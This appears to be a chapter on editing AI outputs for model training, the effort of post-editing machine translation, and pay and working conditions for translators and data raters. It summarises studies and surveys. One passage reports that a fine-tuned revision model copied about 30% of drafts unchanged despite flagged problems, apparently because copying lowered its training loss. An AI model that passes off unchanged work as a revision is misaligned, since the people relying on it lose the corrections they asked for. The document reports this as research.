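*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected edits for its Llama 3 models. Workers chose the better response, said how much better it was, and could then improve it by editing it or telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Because workers were improving a response they had just picked as the better one, they may have been less inclined to change it much.

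For the data in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3*, Nvidia had three to five people comment on each response and a separate group edit it in line with the comments. This should reduce missed errors, because the editor doesn't have to find every problem alone. Nvidia didn't send the editors responses that most commenters found perfect, which needed no changes, or not helpful at all, which needed complete rewriting. Leaving out the perfect ones also keeps unchanged drafts from entering the data as examples of good editing.

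The resulting set has 14,461 edited responses. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought was wrong. In a sample of responses that Nvidia had edited again, these unsatisfactory edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, while the later edits lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first editors cut text because deleting is easier than writing.

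Nvidia used the edits to train a model that revises other models' answers. After supervised fine-tuning, this model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear problems. The human editors had not done this. Wang and colleagues suggest the model learned to copy because people keep most of a draft when they edit it, so copying the draft predicts most of the words correctly and gets a low loss.

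The researchers then trained a reward model to score good edits above both unsatisfactory edits and plain copies, and used it for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had taught the model to keep the draft, and it stopped copying only after training treated copies as failures. Scores on standard benchmarks changed only slightly.

Edits can also train a model to judge writing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that experts had edited to remove clichés and other faults. They point out that both responses in an ordinary comparison may be equally bad, whereas an expert's edit should give at least one better text. Their best reward model picked the better text in 74% of cases on a benchmark where leading general-purpose models of the time did little better than guessing. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time.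 The better paragraph in the training data was always the one a person had worked on, so the reward model could have learned partly to recognise AI writing. The benchmark reduces that concern because it also includes pairs in which people wrote both texts or AI wrote both.

### Light edits and the model's own habits

There is a good argument for keeping edits light. When two responses differ in length, tone and facts, a preference for one doesn't show which difference mattered, and training may reinforce the wrong one. If a worker only changes "weeks" to "days", the model has just one difference to learn from.

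D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4-turbo revise a small Llama 3 model's answers to 32,000 prompts, keeping most of the original text. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo also answered the same prompts from scratch. They then trained the Llama model to favour either the revised or the new answers over its own. With the best training method for each set, the revised answers raised the model's score on a test of difficult questions by up to 7.65 points, and the new answers by up to 2.45.

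That advantage is less certain than it looks. The figures come from the best of 18 versions saved during training, and on a second set of questions the gains were 5.95 and 5.05. Training on the revised answers also worked well only with a loss that explicitly makes the better answer more likely. With ordinary DPO, it produced a gain of only 0.55 points on the first set of questions, compared with 4.0 when GPT-4-turbo chose between two of the Llama model's own answers. The revisions were not especially light either, differing from the originals by about 1,100 characters on average. The experiment supports the idea that focused differences help, but it provides little evidence about the very small edits a hurried worker might make.

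Light edits also have a drawback, because they keep the training data close to what the model already writes. If editors always leave "important" in place because it is correct, no preference pair will compare it with "crucial". DPO then gets no signal to change the model's habit of using the word, and fine-tuning on the edited texts strengthens that habit. As models improve and people change less, fine-tuning on edited texts becomes more like training a model on its own output.

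*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when edits don't fully correct the drafts. In its theory, if an editor has at least a 30% chance of turning any draft into the ideal text, the edited texts as a group are at most 70% as far from ideal as the drafts were. Fine-tuning imitates the edited texts, so collecting more of them may not close the remaining gap. DPO can in principle go further, because it needs only a record of which text, the draft or the edit, is better.

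They tested this with language models simulating users who edit emails and summaries. Some simulated users applied all of their preferences in every edit, while others applied a random selection each time. The table shows how much editing the trained model's responses still needed, relative to their length, from a user who applied every preference. Lower is better.

| | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits |
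|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both losses together | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning on partial edits of summaries barely improved the model. With partial edits, DPO did better than fine-tuning in both tasks, but DPO on full edits of summaries made the model worse than it was before training. Combining the losses worked best by far for summaries, which fits Berger and colleagues' results, but it did not beat DPO alone for emails.

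The simulated users skipped preferences at random, so other edits would include what one left out, and the model could learn every preference from the whole collection. Real editors, however, tend to miss the same fluent errors and keep the same acceptable phrases. The theory also assumes that every draft has some chance of becoming the ideal text, which is false if no editor ever notices a certain error. DPO then avoids teaching that error directly but can't remove it, however many edits the developer collects. To correct it, the developer would need feedback from people who find the error another way, for example by writing their own answer before they see the model's.

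## Effort and fatigue: what correcting takes out of a person

Companies often have people correct a machine's answer rather than write their own, because correcting seems like less work. It nearly always involves less typing, but it is harder to tell whether it takes less time and thought, and harder still to tell whether it leaves people less tired at the end of the day.

### Three kinds of effort

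In a 2001 book on post-editing, the translation researcher Hans Krings divided effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of typing, deleting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the mental work of finding what is wrong with a draft and deciding how to fix it.

Researchers time the work and log keystrokes and mouse clicks, but they can't observe cognitive effort directly. One sign of it is pauses in typing, usually those longer than about a second, because people often stop typing to think. Another is fixations, the moments when an eye tracker records the eyes resting on one spot. More or longer fixations suggest harder mental work. Researchers can also ask translators to rate their own effort, for example from 1 to 9.

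A small edit can take a lot of thought. Suppose the draft of a lease says that the deposit is due "within ten days of completion", and the translator isn't sure whether the source means the completion of the building work or of the contract. They reread two earlier clauses, look up the legal term and change "completion" to "signing". This takes four minutes. The next sentence is clumsy, but the translator sees at once how to fix it and retypes all 15 words in half a minute. The second sentence has a much higher edit rate, although the first took eight times as long.

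*Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017) analysed 721 post-edited sentences from the Dutch newspaper articles whose post-edited versions readers could not pick out. Grammatical errors, such as wrong word order, mostly affected how much people typed and changed. Errors of meaning and logic, such as translating "donned shades" (put on sunglasses) into Dutch as "created shadows", mostly affected how long people took and how often their eyes stopped on the text. The edit rate therefore tends to understate the work that meaning errors cause. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) likewise found that more edits did not necessarily mean more time.

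Time is also an imperfect measure of mental effort. In *Measuring cognitive effort in post-editing*, Rojo López, Vicente López and Tangsgaard Hvelplund (2024) had 18 professionals and 20 students correct a Spanish draft of a newspaper article. The time people took had almost no correlation with how long their fixations lasted (about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the researchers concluded that time may not reflect mental effort. But a longer task should produce more fixations, not necessarily longer ones. The times also included internet searches, which took up between a quarter and a third of the total. The result therefore casts more doubt on using fixation length alone than on using time.

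### Comparing post-editing with translation

Studies that compare translating from scratch with correcting a machine draft disagree, particularly about mental effort. Screen (2017), in *Machine Translation and Welsh*, gave eight professional translators a 316-word information text from a local authority. Four translated it from English into Welsh, and four corrected a draft from Google's older statistical system.

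In *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) had 30 master's students translate two short English texts into Chinese and correct neural machine translations of two others. The four texts were a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual (specialised) and brochures for Coca-Cola and Starbucks (general). In *Translation vs Post-editing of NMT Output*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2020) had 12 Greek professionals translate two short educational texts and correct neural drafts of two others.

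| Experiment | Time when post-editing | Sign of mental effort when post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| English to Welsh | No significant difference | Pauses between edits twice as long in total |
| English to Chinese, specialised texts | Over 3 seconds less per word | 2.2 seconds less pausing per word |
| English to Chinese, general texts | No significant difference | 1.3 seconds less pausing per word |
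| English to Greek | 20% less | Fixations 15% shorter |

Post-editors in the Welsh experiment paused longer than translators partly because they typed less, which weakens what looks like the clearest sign that post-editing is harder. Both groups took just over a minute per segment before their final revision, but the post-editors made 62% fewer keystrokes, which left more time for pauses. Their average pauses before, during and after typing add up to about 55 seconds per segment, compared with 25 for the translators. But the translators could also think while they typed, which pauses don't measure. The experiment shows that the draft saved these people typing but not time. It is weaker evidence that they had to think twice as hard. None of them had training in post-editing, and there were only four people in each group.

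In the Chinese experiment, the machine draft probably saved time on specialised texts because it supplied terms the students would otherwise have had to look up. On the general texts, they seem to have used the time to polish the style. Six students used machine translation on texts they were supposed to translate from scratch, and the researchers excluded those tasks.

Jia and colleagues suggest that post-editing took less mental effort because students stopped looking for other wordings once they found the draft good enough. Someone translating from scratch may think of several wordings and choose among them. If so, students saved some of that effort by leaving machine wording in the final text. Four evaluators chose a sentence translated from scratch as best 60% of the time and a post-edited one 34% of the time, although both kinds scored similarly for fluency and accuracy. That preference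 would fit this explanation, but the evaluators' scores agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

The Greek professionals also made 62% fewer keystrokes when post-editing. The texts they corrected were longer and harder than the ones they translated, so the time saving is probably real. However, they could not use dictionaries or the internet, as they normally would in both jobs.

Their eye movements show that all of the saving in viewing time came from the source text. When translating, they looked at the source for an average of 4.4 minutes and at their own translation for 4.0. When post-editing, they looked at the source for 2.0 minutes and at the draft for 4.7. Some of this is efficient, because a post-editor doesn't have to work out every sentence from scratch. But less time on the source may also mean less checking for omissions. Stasimioti and Sosoni had not yet analysed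 the quality of the finished texts.

The choice of measure can make results look more contradictory than they are. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports that post-editing took 63% less time and involved 63% fewer pauses, but that the average pause was 12% longer. Total pause time would therefore have fallen by nearly 60%, but a researcher who looked only at the length of pauses would conclude that post-editing was harder.

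A meta-analysis of eye-tracking studies, *Association Between Machine Translation Post-Editing and Post-Editors' Cognition*, links post-editing with greater mental effort and suggests that the errors of older statistical systems may be partly responsible. The Chinese, Greek and Hindi results link it with less effort. With a good neural draft, correcting a short text probably takes less mental effort than translating it, though part of the reduction may come from people considering fewer alternatives and reading less of the source.

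### How much the saving depends on the language

Even where post-editing saves time, the amount saved varies a great deal. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals, three for each of six languages, translated the same English documents. For each document and language, one translator worked without a draft, one corrected a Google Translate draft and one corrected a draft from mBART-50, a weaker system that anyone can download. The table shows the typical speed without a draft and the typical gain with each system.

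| Language | Words per minute without a draft | Gain with Google | Gain with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 32% | 23% |

With mBART-50, the gains were largest for Dutch and Italian, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms. The gain was small for Ukrainian, which is also related to English but whose words change form much more. This pattern is plausible, but with three translators per language, one unusually slow or fast person could change a figure considerably. Sarti and colleagues also did not assess the finished translations, so some of the faster work may have been less careful.

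Much better drafts clearly saved time in several languages, but slightly better ones may not. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment with Czech drafts, each extra BLEU point of draft quality was associated with 0.044 seconds more work per word, which is close to no difference. Differences between people can matter more than differences between tools. In *QE4PE*, the editors who were fastest before the main task generally remained the fastest during it, whichever highlights they had.

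Translators don't always notice the time they save. In *DivEMT*, all 18 worked faster with machine drafts, but four said afterwards that post-editing had been slower. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a few very bad drafts shaped their impression. This is a reason to be cautious about the evidence on fatigue, most of which comes from translators' own accounts.

### Fatigue over a working day

Fatigue is a decline in performance or alertness with time spent on a task. It is different from difficulty. A translator may struggle with a contract clause at nine in the morning without being tired, and may lose concentration over easy sentences at four in the afternoon.

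Few studies directly measure fatigue in post-editing. Mao (2022), in *Differentiated measurements for fatigue and demotivation/amotivation in translation*, points out that researchers running translation experiments try to keep fatigue from affecting their results but largely neglect to measure it. One way they limit it is by using short texts. Rojo López and colleagues chose a 191-word article partly to avoid tiring participants, and note that other eye-tracking studies of translation also use texts of fewer than 200 words. Such experiments can't show how fatigue affects translators several hours into a working day.

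In *DivEMT*, each translator worked through more than 100 short documents. Sarti and colleagues checked whether document order helped explain how long people took, and dropped it from their analysis because it made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about fatigue, but translators speed up as they get used to a task and may slow down as they tire, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The translators also had ample time to finish, so they may have stopped when they were tired. A tired translator can also keep up the same speed while missing more errors.

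The claim that post-editing is more tiring than translation therefore rests mainly on self-report. Translators' accounts are still useful, since feeling tired is part of fatigue, but they may mix fatigue with a loss of motivation, which Mao warns can distort measurements of fatigue. A translator who resents post-editing might slow down or stop looking for errors, much as a tired one would. A break would help the tired translator much more than the resentful one.

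### Watching for rare errors

Psychologists have spent much longer studying vigilance, a simpler kind of checking in which people watch continuously for rare events. In 1948 Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, published experiments in which people watched a pointer for two hours as it moved in small steps around a blank clock face. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally made a double jump, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

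One explanation for the decline is that people get bored and their attention wanders when there is little to do. Another is that watching for something that rarely happens is hard work that people can't keep up. Joel Warm and colleagues argued for this second view in 2008, partly because people describe vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even in short sessions. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a particular kind of object, somewhat as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

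Better drafts make post-editing more like these tasks. If a translator is checking a manual of 200 sentences and every second sentence has an error, they are constantly typing, looking things up and choosing words. If the draft has only four errors, they still have to compare all 200 sentences with the source, but they nearly always just click to confirm that nothing is wrong. Each sentence takes less effort, yet it may be harder to concentrate for a whole afternoon. The students who corrected the more idiomatic GPT-5 draft may have missed more errors partly for this reason, although nobody recorded whether they missed more towards the end.

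There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in translation. Each jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment, whereas a mistranslation stays on the screen and the translator can go back to it. Translators also set their own pace, and a text is more interesting than a clock face. The vigilance research makes it plausible that better drafts are duller or more tiring to check, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Researchers could measure this by planting similar errors early and late in a full day's work, and swapping the early and late errors for half the translators so that any difference in difficulty evens out.

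### Speed over an annotation session

Feedback work can involve even less typing than post-editing. A worker comparing two long answers about tax law may read and check for ten minutes, then click once. The number of clicks is therefore almost no guide to effort. Time is usually more informative, but changes in speed over a session are hard to interpret.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) timed annotators as they judged English-to-German translations under either ESA or the more detailed MQM. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Each further segment took an average of 0.17 seconds less under ESA and 0.20 seconds less under MQM. At that rate, annotators would be 17 to 20 seconds faster per segment after 100 segments, which is a large saving, though the speed-up can't continue forever.

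Kocmi and colleagues call this a learning effect, and much of it probably is. Annotators get used to the program and no longer have to reread the instructions. The experiment also included 13 translations of each source text, so some annotators may have seen the same source more than once. But people also speed up when they read less carefully, check fewer facts or stop marking minor errors, and a graph of time alone can't distinguish this from learning.

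Suppose an annotator takes 50 seconds per segment at the beginning of a session and 30 at the end. If they find 8 out of 10 planted errors both times, they have become more efficient. If they drop from 8 to 5, they have become less careful, perhaps because they are tired. Kocmi and colleagues included corrupted segments as attention checks but report only averages for the whole task, which don't show whether attention declined.

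Practice can also distort comparisons between tools. In *QE4PE*, two-thirds of the editors who had highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts with them than without, some taking up to twice as long. But they did the part without highlights last, so practice may explain some of the difference.

The translators who checked GPT-4's error marks treated them much the same way throughout, but they could still have become worse at finding errors that GPT-4 had missed. A decline in accuracy would be hard to detect anyway, because people are inconsistent even when they aren't tired. Kocmi and colleagues had the same annotators repeat the task two months later. Under MQM, an annotator's second set of error marks overlapped with the first in only about 30% of cases. With differences that large, a study could easily miss a moderate effect of fatigue unless it had many annotators or planted known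 errors.

The annotators chose their own breaks, which lasted from several minutes to several hours, so the experiment can't show how much a break helps or how long a batch should be. A developer could test this by randomly assigning workers shorter or longer batches, with planted errors near the beginning and end of each. Shuffling the items separately for each worker also helps, because if everyone judges one model's outputs first and another's last, any change in the workers' attention over the session will look like a difference between the models.

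## Pay: by the word, by the hour and by the edit

Clients usually pay for post-editing by the word or by the hour, and sometimes by how much the translator changes. A translator may spend four minutes working out whether "completion" refers to the building work or the contract, then change only one word. Whether the client pays for those four minutes depends on the payment method.

### A discounted word rate

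Most agencies, the companies that pass work from clients to freelancers, pay for post-editing (correcting a machine draft) by the word. They discount their rate for translating from scratch, then multiply it by the number of words in the source text. Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, cite guidance from the French translators' society that puts full post-editing at 70% to 80% of the translation rate and light post-editing as low as 30%.

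Both sides know the price before the work starts, but the translator bears the risk of a bad draft. A good draft lets the translator finish early and earn more per hour, while the extra hours spent fixing a bad one are unpaid.

Suppose a translator working from scratch writes 500 words an hour at €0.10 a word and earns €50 an hour. If correcting machine drafts pays half as much per word, the translator has to correct 1,000 words an hour to earn the same amount. The table shows the speed needed at smaller discounts.

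| Discount | Extra speed needed to earn €50 an hour | Time left for a 20-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 144 seconds |
| 20% | 25% | 115 seconds |
| 30% | 43% | 101 seconds |
| 40% | 67% | 86 seconds |
| 50% | 100% | 72 seconds |

At half rate, a 20-word sentence pays €1. For a translator aiming to earn €50 an hour, four minutes spent on "completion" are worth €3.33. A flat discount therefore rewards making too few changes, because each further improvement takes time but doesn't raise the fee.

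The same discount on the same document can raise one translator's hourly pay and lower another's, because machine drafts save some translators more time than others. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the time saved with Google's drafts would have made up for a 40% discount in Dutch, Italian, Arabic and Ukrainian, but not even for a 30% discount in Turkish and Vietnamese. With the weaker of the two systems, only the Italian translators saved enough time to make up for a 40% discount.

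The pay cut can be very large. A translator quoted in Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union* had to accept a 30% discount and often earned about 40% of what he should have per hour. If his rate was 70% of normal, he must have worked at about 57% of his normal speed, so correcting the draft took him much longer than translating would have. This is only one person's account, but *Beyond words* (Palmer, 2026) describes the same problem more generally. When the work goes more slowly than the agency assumed, translators can either work the extra time unpaid or risk their reputation by delivering a worse text.

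Agencies can base the discount on a test. Girletti and Lefer describe a suggestion from RWS's blog that the translator post-edit for an hour and divide their usual hourly rate by the number of words they corrected. Someone who charges €40 an hour and corrects 800 words would ask for €0.05 a word. The translator still earns less than their usual hourly rate if the rest of the document is harder. Acolad, another translation company, has two linguists test each system and language pair, then applies the resulting discount to everyone who works with that combination, so anyone slower than those two earns less per hour.

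### An hourly rate

Under an hourly rate, the client pays for the extra time a bad draft takes. The translator can look up a term, or check a sentence and leave it unchanged, without losing money. But the client doesn't know the final cost in advance, and a slow translator earns more than a fast one for the same text.

The translator bears the risk again if the agency decides beforehand how many hours to pay for. If it pays for two hours at €40 and the job takes three, the translator earns under €27 an hour.

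Girletti and Lefer have suggested that fast, experienced translators could charge more per hour to make up for billing fewer hours. British evidence indicates that this is difficult. *Freelance Translator Rates* (Walker, Ivins and Lambert, 2024) analysed a 2023 survey that 692 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting completed. Median hourly rates hardly rose after the first ten years of experience, although the gap between the highest and lowest rates widened. Many translators in the wider survey did not raise their rates regularly because they feared losing clients.

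### Pay by measured edits or editing time

Some agencies use software to compare the draft with the finished text and pay more per word if the translator changed more. In principle this shares the risk of a bad draft, because the translator has to edit it more and so earns more. But it pays for changing text, not for checking it. Palmer reports that some agencies pay only for the segments a translator has edited. Under that rule, a translator who checks a correct sentence against its source and leaves it alone earns nothing for it, but could earn the full rate by changing "also" to "in addition".

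Needless changes like this waste the client's money and can skew a model's training. A developer who treats every edit as a preference would train the model to write "in addition" instead of "also".

Girletti and Lefer had 20 master's students correct two French drafts, then work out what they would have earned under each pay method. One was a 196-word product description that needed a full edit, and the other was a 234-word set of kettle instructions that needed a light one. The word rates were €0.08 for full editing and €0.03 for light editing, and the hourly rate was €30. Under the edit-based scheme, they would have earned €0.01 a word for an unchanged text, €0.04 if they changed up to 25% of it, €0.08 for 26% to 74%, and €0.10 above that.

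| Pay method | Product description | Kettle instructions |
|---|---|---|
| By the word | €15.68 | €7.02 |
| By the minute, average | €8.63 | €5.15 |
| By the minute, range | €2 to €32.50 | €0.50 to €25 |
| By edits, most students | €7.84 | €9.36 |
| By edits, highest | €15.68 | €18.72 |

The jump from €7.84 to €15.68 can tempt translators to make needless edits. In a 200-word text, going from 50 edits to 52 would raise the edit rate from 25% to 26% and double the fee from about €8 to €16. An agency could use smaller steps, but a translator would still gain from each unnecessary change.

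Measuring editing time has a similar flaw. The students worked in Matecat, an online editor that did not count time spent reading segments they left unchanged. It recorded one student as correcting the kettle instructions in about a minute, which is hardly enough time to read them.

Before doing the sums, nine of the 20 students thought pay by time was the fairest method, seven chose pay by edits and four chose the word rate. Afterwards, ten of the 15 who answered wanted the word rate, five wanted pay by time and nobody wanted pay by edits. The students may simply have preferred the method that had just paid most of them best for the product description. The word rate of €0.08 was also higher than Belgian agencies usually pay.

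### Rates in Belgium and Switzerland

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 370 freelance translators in the two countries between June 2024 and January 2025. The table gives average rates in euros. Revision here means checking another person's translation.

| | Translation | Post-editing | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian freelancers, agencies, per word | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
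| Belgian freelancers, agencies, per hour | 35 | 33 | 38 |
| Swiss freelancers, direct clients, per hour | Not reported | 99 | 94 |
| Swiss freelancers, Swiss agencies, per hour | Not reported | 53 | 60 |

The Belgian word rates come from 90 people for translation and 40 for post-editing. The hourly figures for agency post-editing are much less reliable because they come from seven people in Belgium and six in Switzerland.

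Belgian agencies pay about 40% less per word for post-editing than for translation, so a translator has to work two-thirds faster to earn the same per hour. The Greek professionals who saved 20% of their time by post-editing would have earned a quarter less per hour at that discount. Translators also receive less than the average rate suggests, because in 81% of cases agencies applied a further discount for text that resembled earlier translations.

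Most translators would rather charge for post-editing by the hour, including 73% of the Belgians who answered and 81% of the Swiss. But Belgian agencies paid by the source word in 63 of 79 cases and by the hour in nine. Swiss translators' direct clients paid by the hour more often, in 44 of 62 cases.

Post-editing for agencies also produced the most dissatisfaction. Girletti and Lefer's (2025) *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* gives more detail on the Belgian translators, who were unhappy with 48% of the agency rates they reported for post-editing and 34% of those for translation. Only 21% were satisfied with their income from post-editing for agencies. Across all their work, 38% of Belgians and 60% of Swiss were satisfied with their income.

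Girletti and Lefer conclude that translators object more to how much they earn than to how clients calculate it. This fits the reasons translators gave, which were mostly about low rates. But only about half of the 47 Belgians who rated word-based pricing for post-editing were satisfied with it, compared with more than 70% for translation. Complaints about the amount and the method are also hard to separate, because a word rate becomes a low hourly wage whenever the draft is bad. The comparison with Switzerland doesn't show which matters more, because Swiss translators rely more on direct clients, who pay more for translation and revision as well as for post-editing.

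### Falling rates and cheaper work

The evidence on whether rates have fallen is mixed. In Belgium, agencies paid about €0.10 a word for translation in 2018 and still do, so the rate has fallen after inflation. The average rate paid by direct clients fell from €0.13 to €0.12. According to Girletti and Lefer, the 2024 edition of the European Language Industry Survey was the first to record an overall fall in freelancers' prices and workload. But in another European survey that year, about 70% of 600 respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same.

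In the 2025 edition, 57% of freelancers earned enough from freelancing. The figure for everyone who had tried to make a living from it may be lower, because 29% fewer freelancers answered than the year before and some of the worst paid may have left the profession. Bowker and Rodrigues cite the 2026 edition for more reports of a drop in available work.

A translator's income can fall even if no rate does. Someone who translates 10,000 words a week at €0.10 a word earns €1,000. If half of that work becomes post-editing at €0.06 a word, the same number of words brings in €800. Post-editing may save some time, but that only helps if the translator has other paid work to fill it. Bowker and Rodrigues note that British translators who did more post-editing tended to see their pay as less fair.

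### The buyers' case

Buyers have good reasons to prefer a word rate. They can quote a price to their own client before the work begins, and they don't have to check how long a freelancer spent on it. Girletti and Lefer cite a discussion in which representatives of eight British language companies considered hourly rates and pay by edits the least useful methods, though they recognised that word rates can be unfair to freelancers. Agencies are under pressure too. Half of the companies in the 2025 European survey reported that AI had directly harmed their business, because clients either outsourced less or wanted cheaper post-editing.

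A client can also reasonably pay less when a machine has done part of the work, provided the translator shares in the saving. Translated, the Italian firm that supplied annotators to Nvidia, has published a policy of lowering its word rate as drafts improve while letting translators' hourly earnings rise. In its example, a translator called Hanna earns €24 an hour at 600 words an hour. Better drafts raise her speed by 50%, to 900 words an hour, and her earnings to €30 an hour.

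Her rate per word falls from €0.04 to about €0.033. At the old rate, 900 words would have earned her €36, so she keeps half of the extra €12 and the company and its clients get the other half. This is more generous than a discount based on a guess, because the company sets the rate by the average time translators take to edit a word.

However, the example is a projection, and an average gain can hide individual losses. At the new rate, Hanna has to reach 720 words an hour just to match her old €24. A colleague who gets only 10% faster would earn €22 an hour. Hanna's weekly income also depends on how much work there is. If she gets 18,000 words a week both before and after the change, her hours fall from 30 to 20 and her income falls from €720 to €600.

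Translated's figures for editing time may also be too low. The company measures editing time with Matecat, an editor it developed, which ignored the time students spent on unchanged segments. If the company's figures leave out such time too, they will understate the work more as drafts improve and more segments need only a check.

### Hourly pay and timers in feedback work

Pay for feedback work varies even more widely. Mercor, a US company that recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to train models, reported average pay of more than $85 an hour in 2025. That year the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour, or $22,620 a year. Neither figure describes the whole workforce, because Mercor's average reflects its specialists and a union may be more likely to reach workers with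 complaints. Pay in poorer countries can be far lower. *TIME* reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and abusive text for an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour.

The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that pay for rating Google's AI outputs at the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for specialist raters. *WIRED* reported the same month that specialist raters GlobalLogic employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through another contractor earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

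A time limit can put raters under the same pressure that a low word rate puts on translators, even when the raters are paid by the hour. One rater told the *Guardian* that the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. At $16 an hour, that cuts the labour cost of a task from $8 to $4. The rater still earns the same per hour but has half the time for each judgment, like a translator who must work twice as fast to earn the same hourly income at half the word rate.

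Companies have also cut hourly rates directly. In November 2025, US news outlets reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta with about 5,000 workers and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of nearly a quarter.

### Unpaid time

A worker's real hourly pay also depends on how much of their working time the company counts. Suppose a platform pays $3 for a comparison that takes 12 minutes, or $15 an hour. If the worker also spends four unpaid minutes reading new instructions and two waiting for the next task, the $3 covers 18 minutes and the real rate is $10 an hour.

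Several US lawsuits concern this kind of gap. In complaints filed in December 2024 and January 2025, workers accused Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, of underpaying them and wrongly treating them as independent contractors instead of employees. A May 2025 lawsuit against Surge AI made similar allegations, including that workers had to complete training without pay. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale AI's pay practices but dropped the case in 2025.

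In 2021 Carlos Toxtli, Siddharth Suri and Saiph Savage recorded the activity of 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers spent a third of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and managing payments. Their median pay, counting that time, was $2.83 an hour. Current feedback projects often provide a steadier supply of longer tasks, so the unpaid share may be smaller.

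### Whether higher pay improves the work

None of this evidence shows that lower pay or shorter time limits have made feedback worse. The rater whose time was halved doubted the quality of her own work, which is a good reason to investigate. But the *Guardian* had no way to compare her ratings under the two limits.

Experiments have tested the effect of pay more directly. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had workers on Mechanical Turk put traffic-camera pictures in chronological order, and varied how much they were paid. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. Whatever they were paid, workers tended to think they deserved a little more. Mason and Watts concluded that workers based their idea of what the work was worth on what they were paid, so those who were paid more did not feel better rewarded.

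In a second experiment, workers searched for words hidden in puzzles. Paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found, so the method of payment mattered more than the amount. But the workers earned only a few cents and didn't depend on the money, so we can learn little from the results about a translator who needs to correct 1,000 words an hour to make a living.

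Bonuses for good work can help when extra effort improves the result. In a 2015 study by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy found more errors when proofreading, as long as the bonus was large enough. Bonuses did not help with tasks such as reading handwriting, where trying harder makes little difference. Looking for a missing "not" in a translation is probably more like proofreading, while choosing the more pleasant of two poems may be more like reading handwriting.

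In *The Economics of Human Oversight* (2023), Johann Laux, Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen tested how pay and instructions affected the accuracy of 307 people labelling images. Extra pay and clear rules each improved accuracy, and the group given both did best, at 87.5%. Clear rules improved accuracy at a lower cost than extra pay. By contrast, the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered people checking greenhouse gas figures made no difference. Only the most accurate tenth could win it, so many participants may have thought they had little chance.

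A company can pay for accuracy only if it knows some of the right answers. It can plant errors for workers to find when they check facts or translations, but most preference comparisons have no right answer. If it instead pays raters for agreeing with each other, it encourages them to guess what the others will choose. When all the raters see the same pre-filled suggestion, accepting it is the safest choice.

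Cutting the time per item seems more likely to harm quality than cutting pay, because workers can't check a source they have no time to open. The evidence is mixed, though. Time pressure made the pathology experts' AI-induced errors larger but not more frequent, and the fast editors in *QE4PE* improved the drafts about as much as the slow ones. But those editors chose their own speed, so their results don't show that a careful worker would do as well with half the time.

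Cutting pay may also change who does the work. In a 2016 study, Daniel Chen and John Horton lowered the pay of online workers partway through a job, and more of them quit, though fewer did when the employer gave a reasonable explanation. There was some evidence that those who stayed after an unreasonable explanation did worse work. Translators also turn down work because of low pay. Among the French translators who refused post-editing, 54% gave low rates as a reason, according to Girletti and Lefer. If the most skilled people have the most alternatives, they will probably leave first, and the average quality of the work could fall even if everyone who stays is as careful as before.

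## Welfare: control, skill and recognition at work

Low rates are one reason translators refuse post-editing, but better pay alone would not give them more control over the work or more chance to use their skills. Pay, control and use of skill are separate parts of a worker's welfare.

### The parts of welfare

Besides pay, welfare at work includes:

- control, meaning how far workers can decide how and when to do a task, and influence the rules they work under;
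- skill, meaning whether the job uses what they know and lets them learn more;
- recognition, meaning whether clients, employers and the public value the work;
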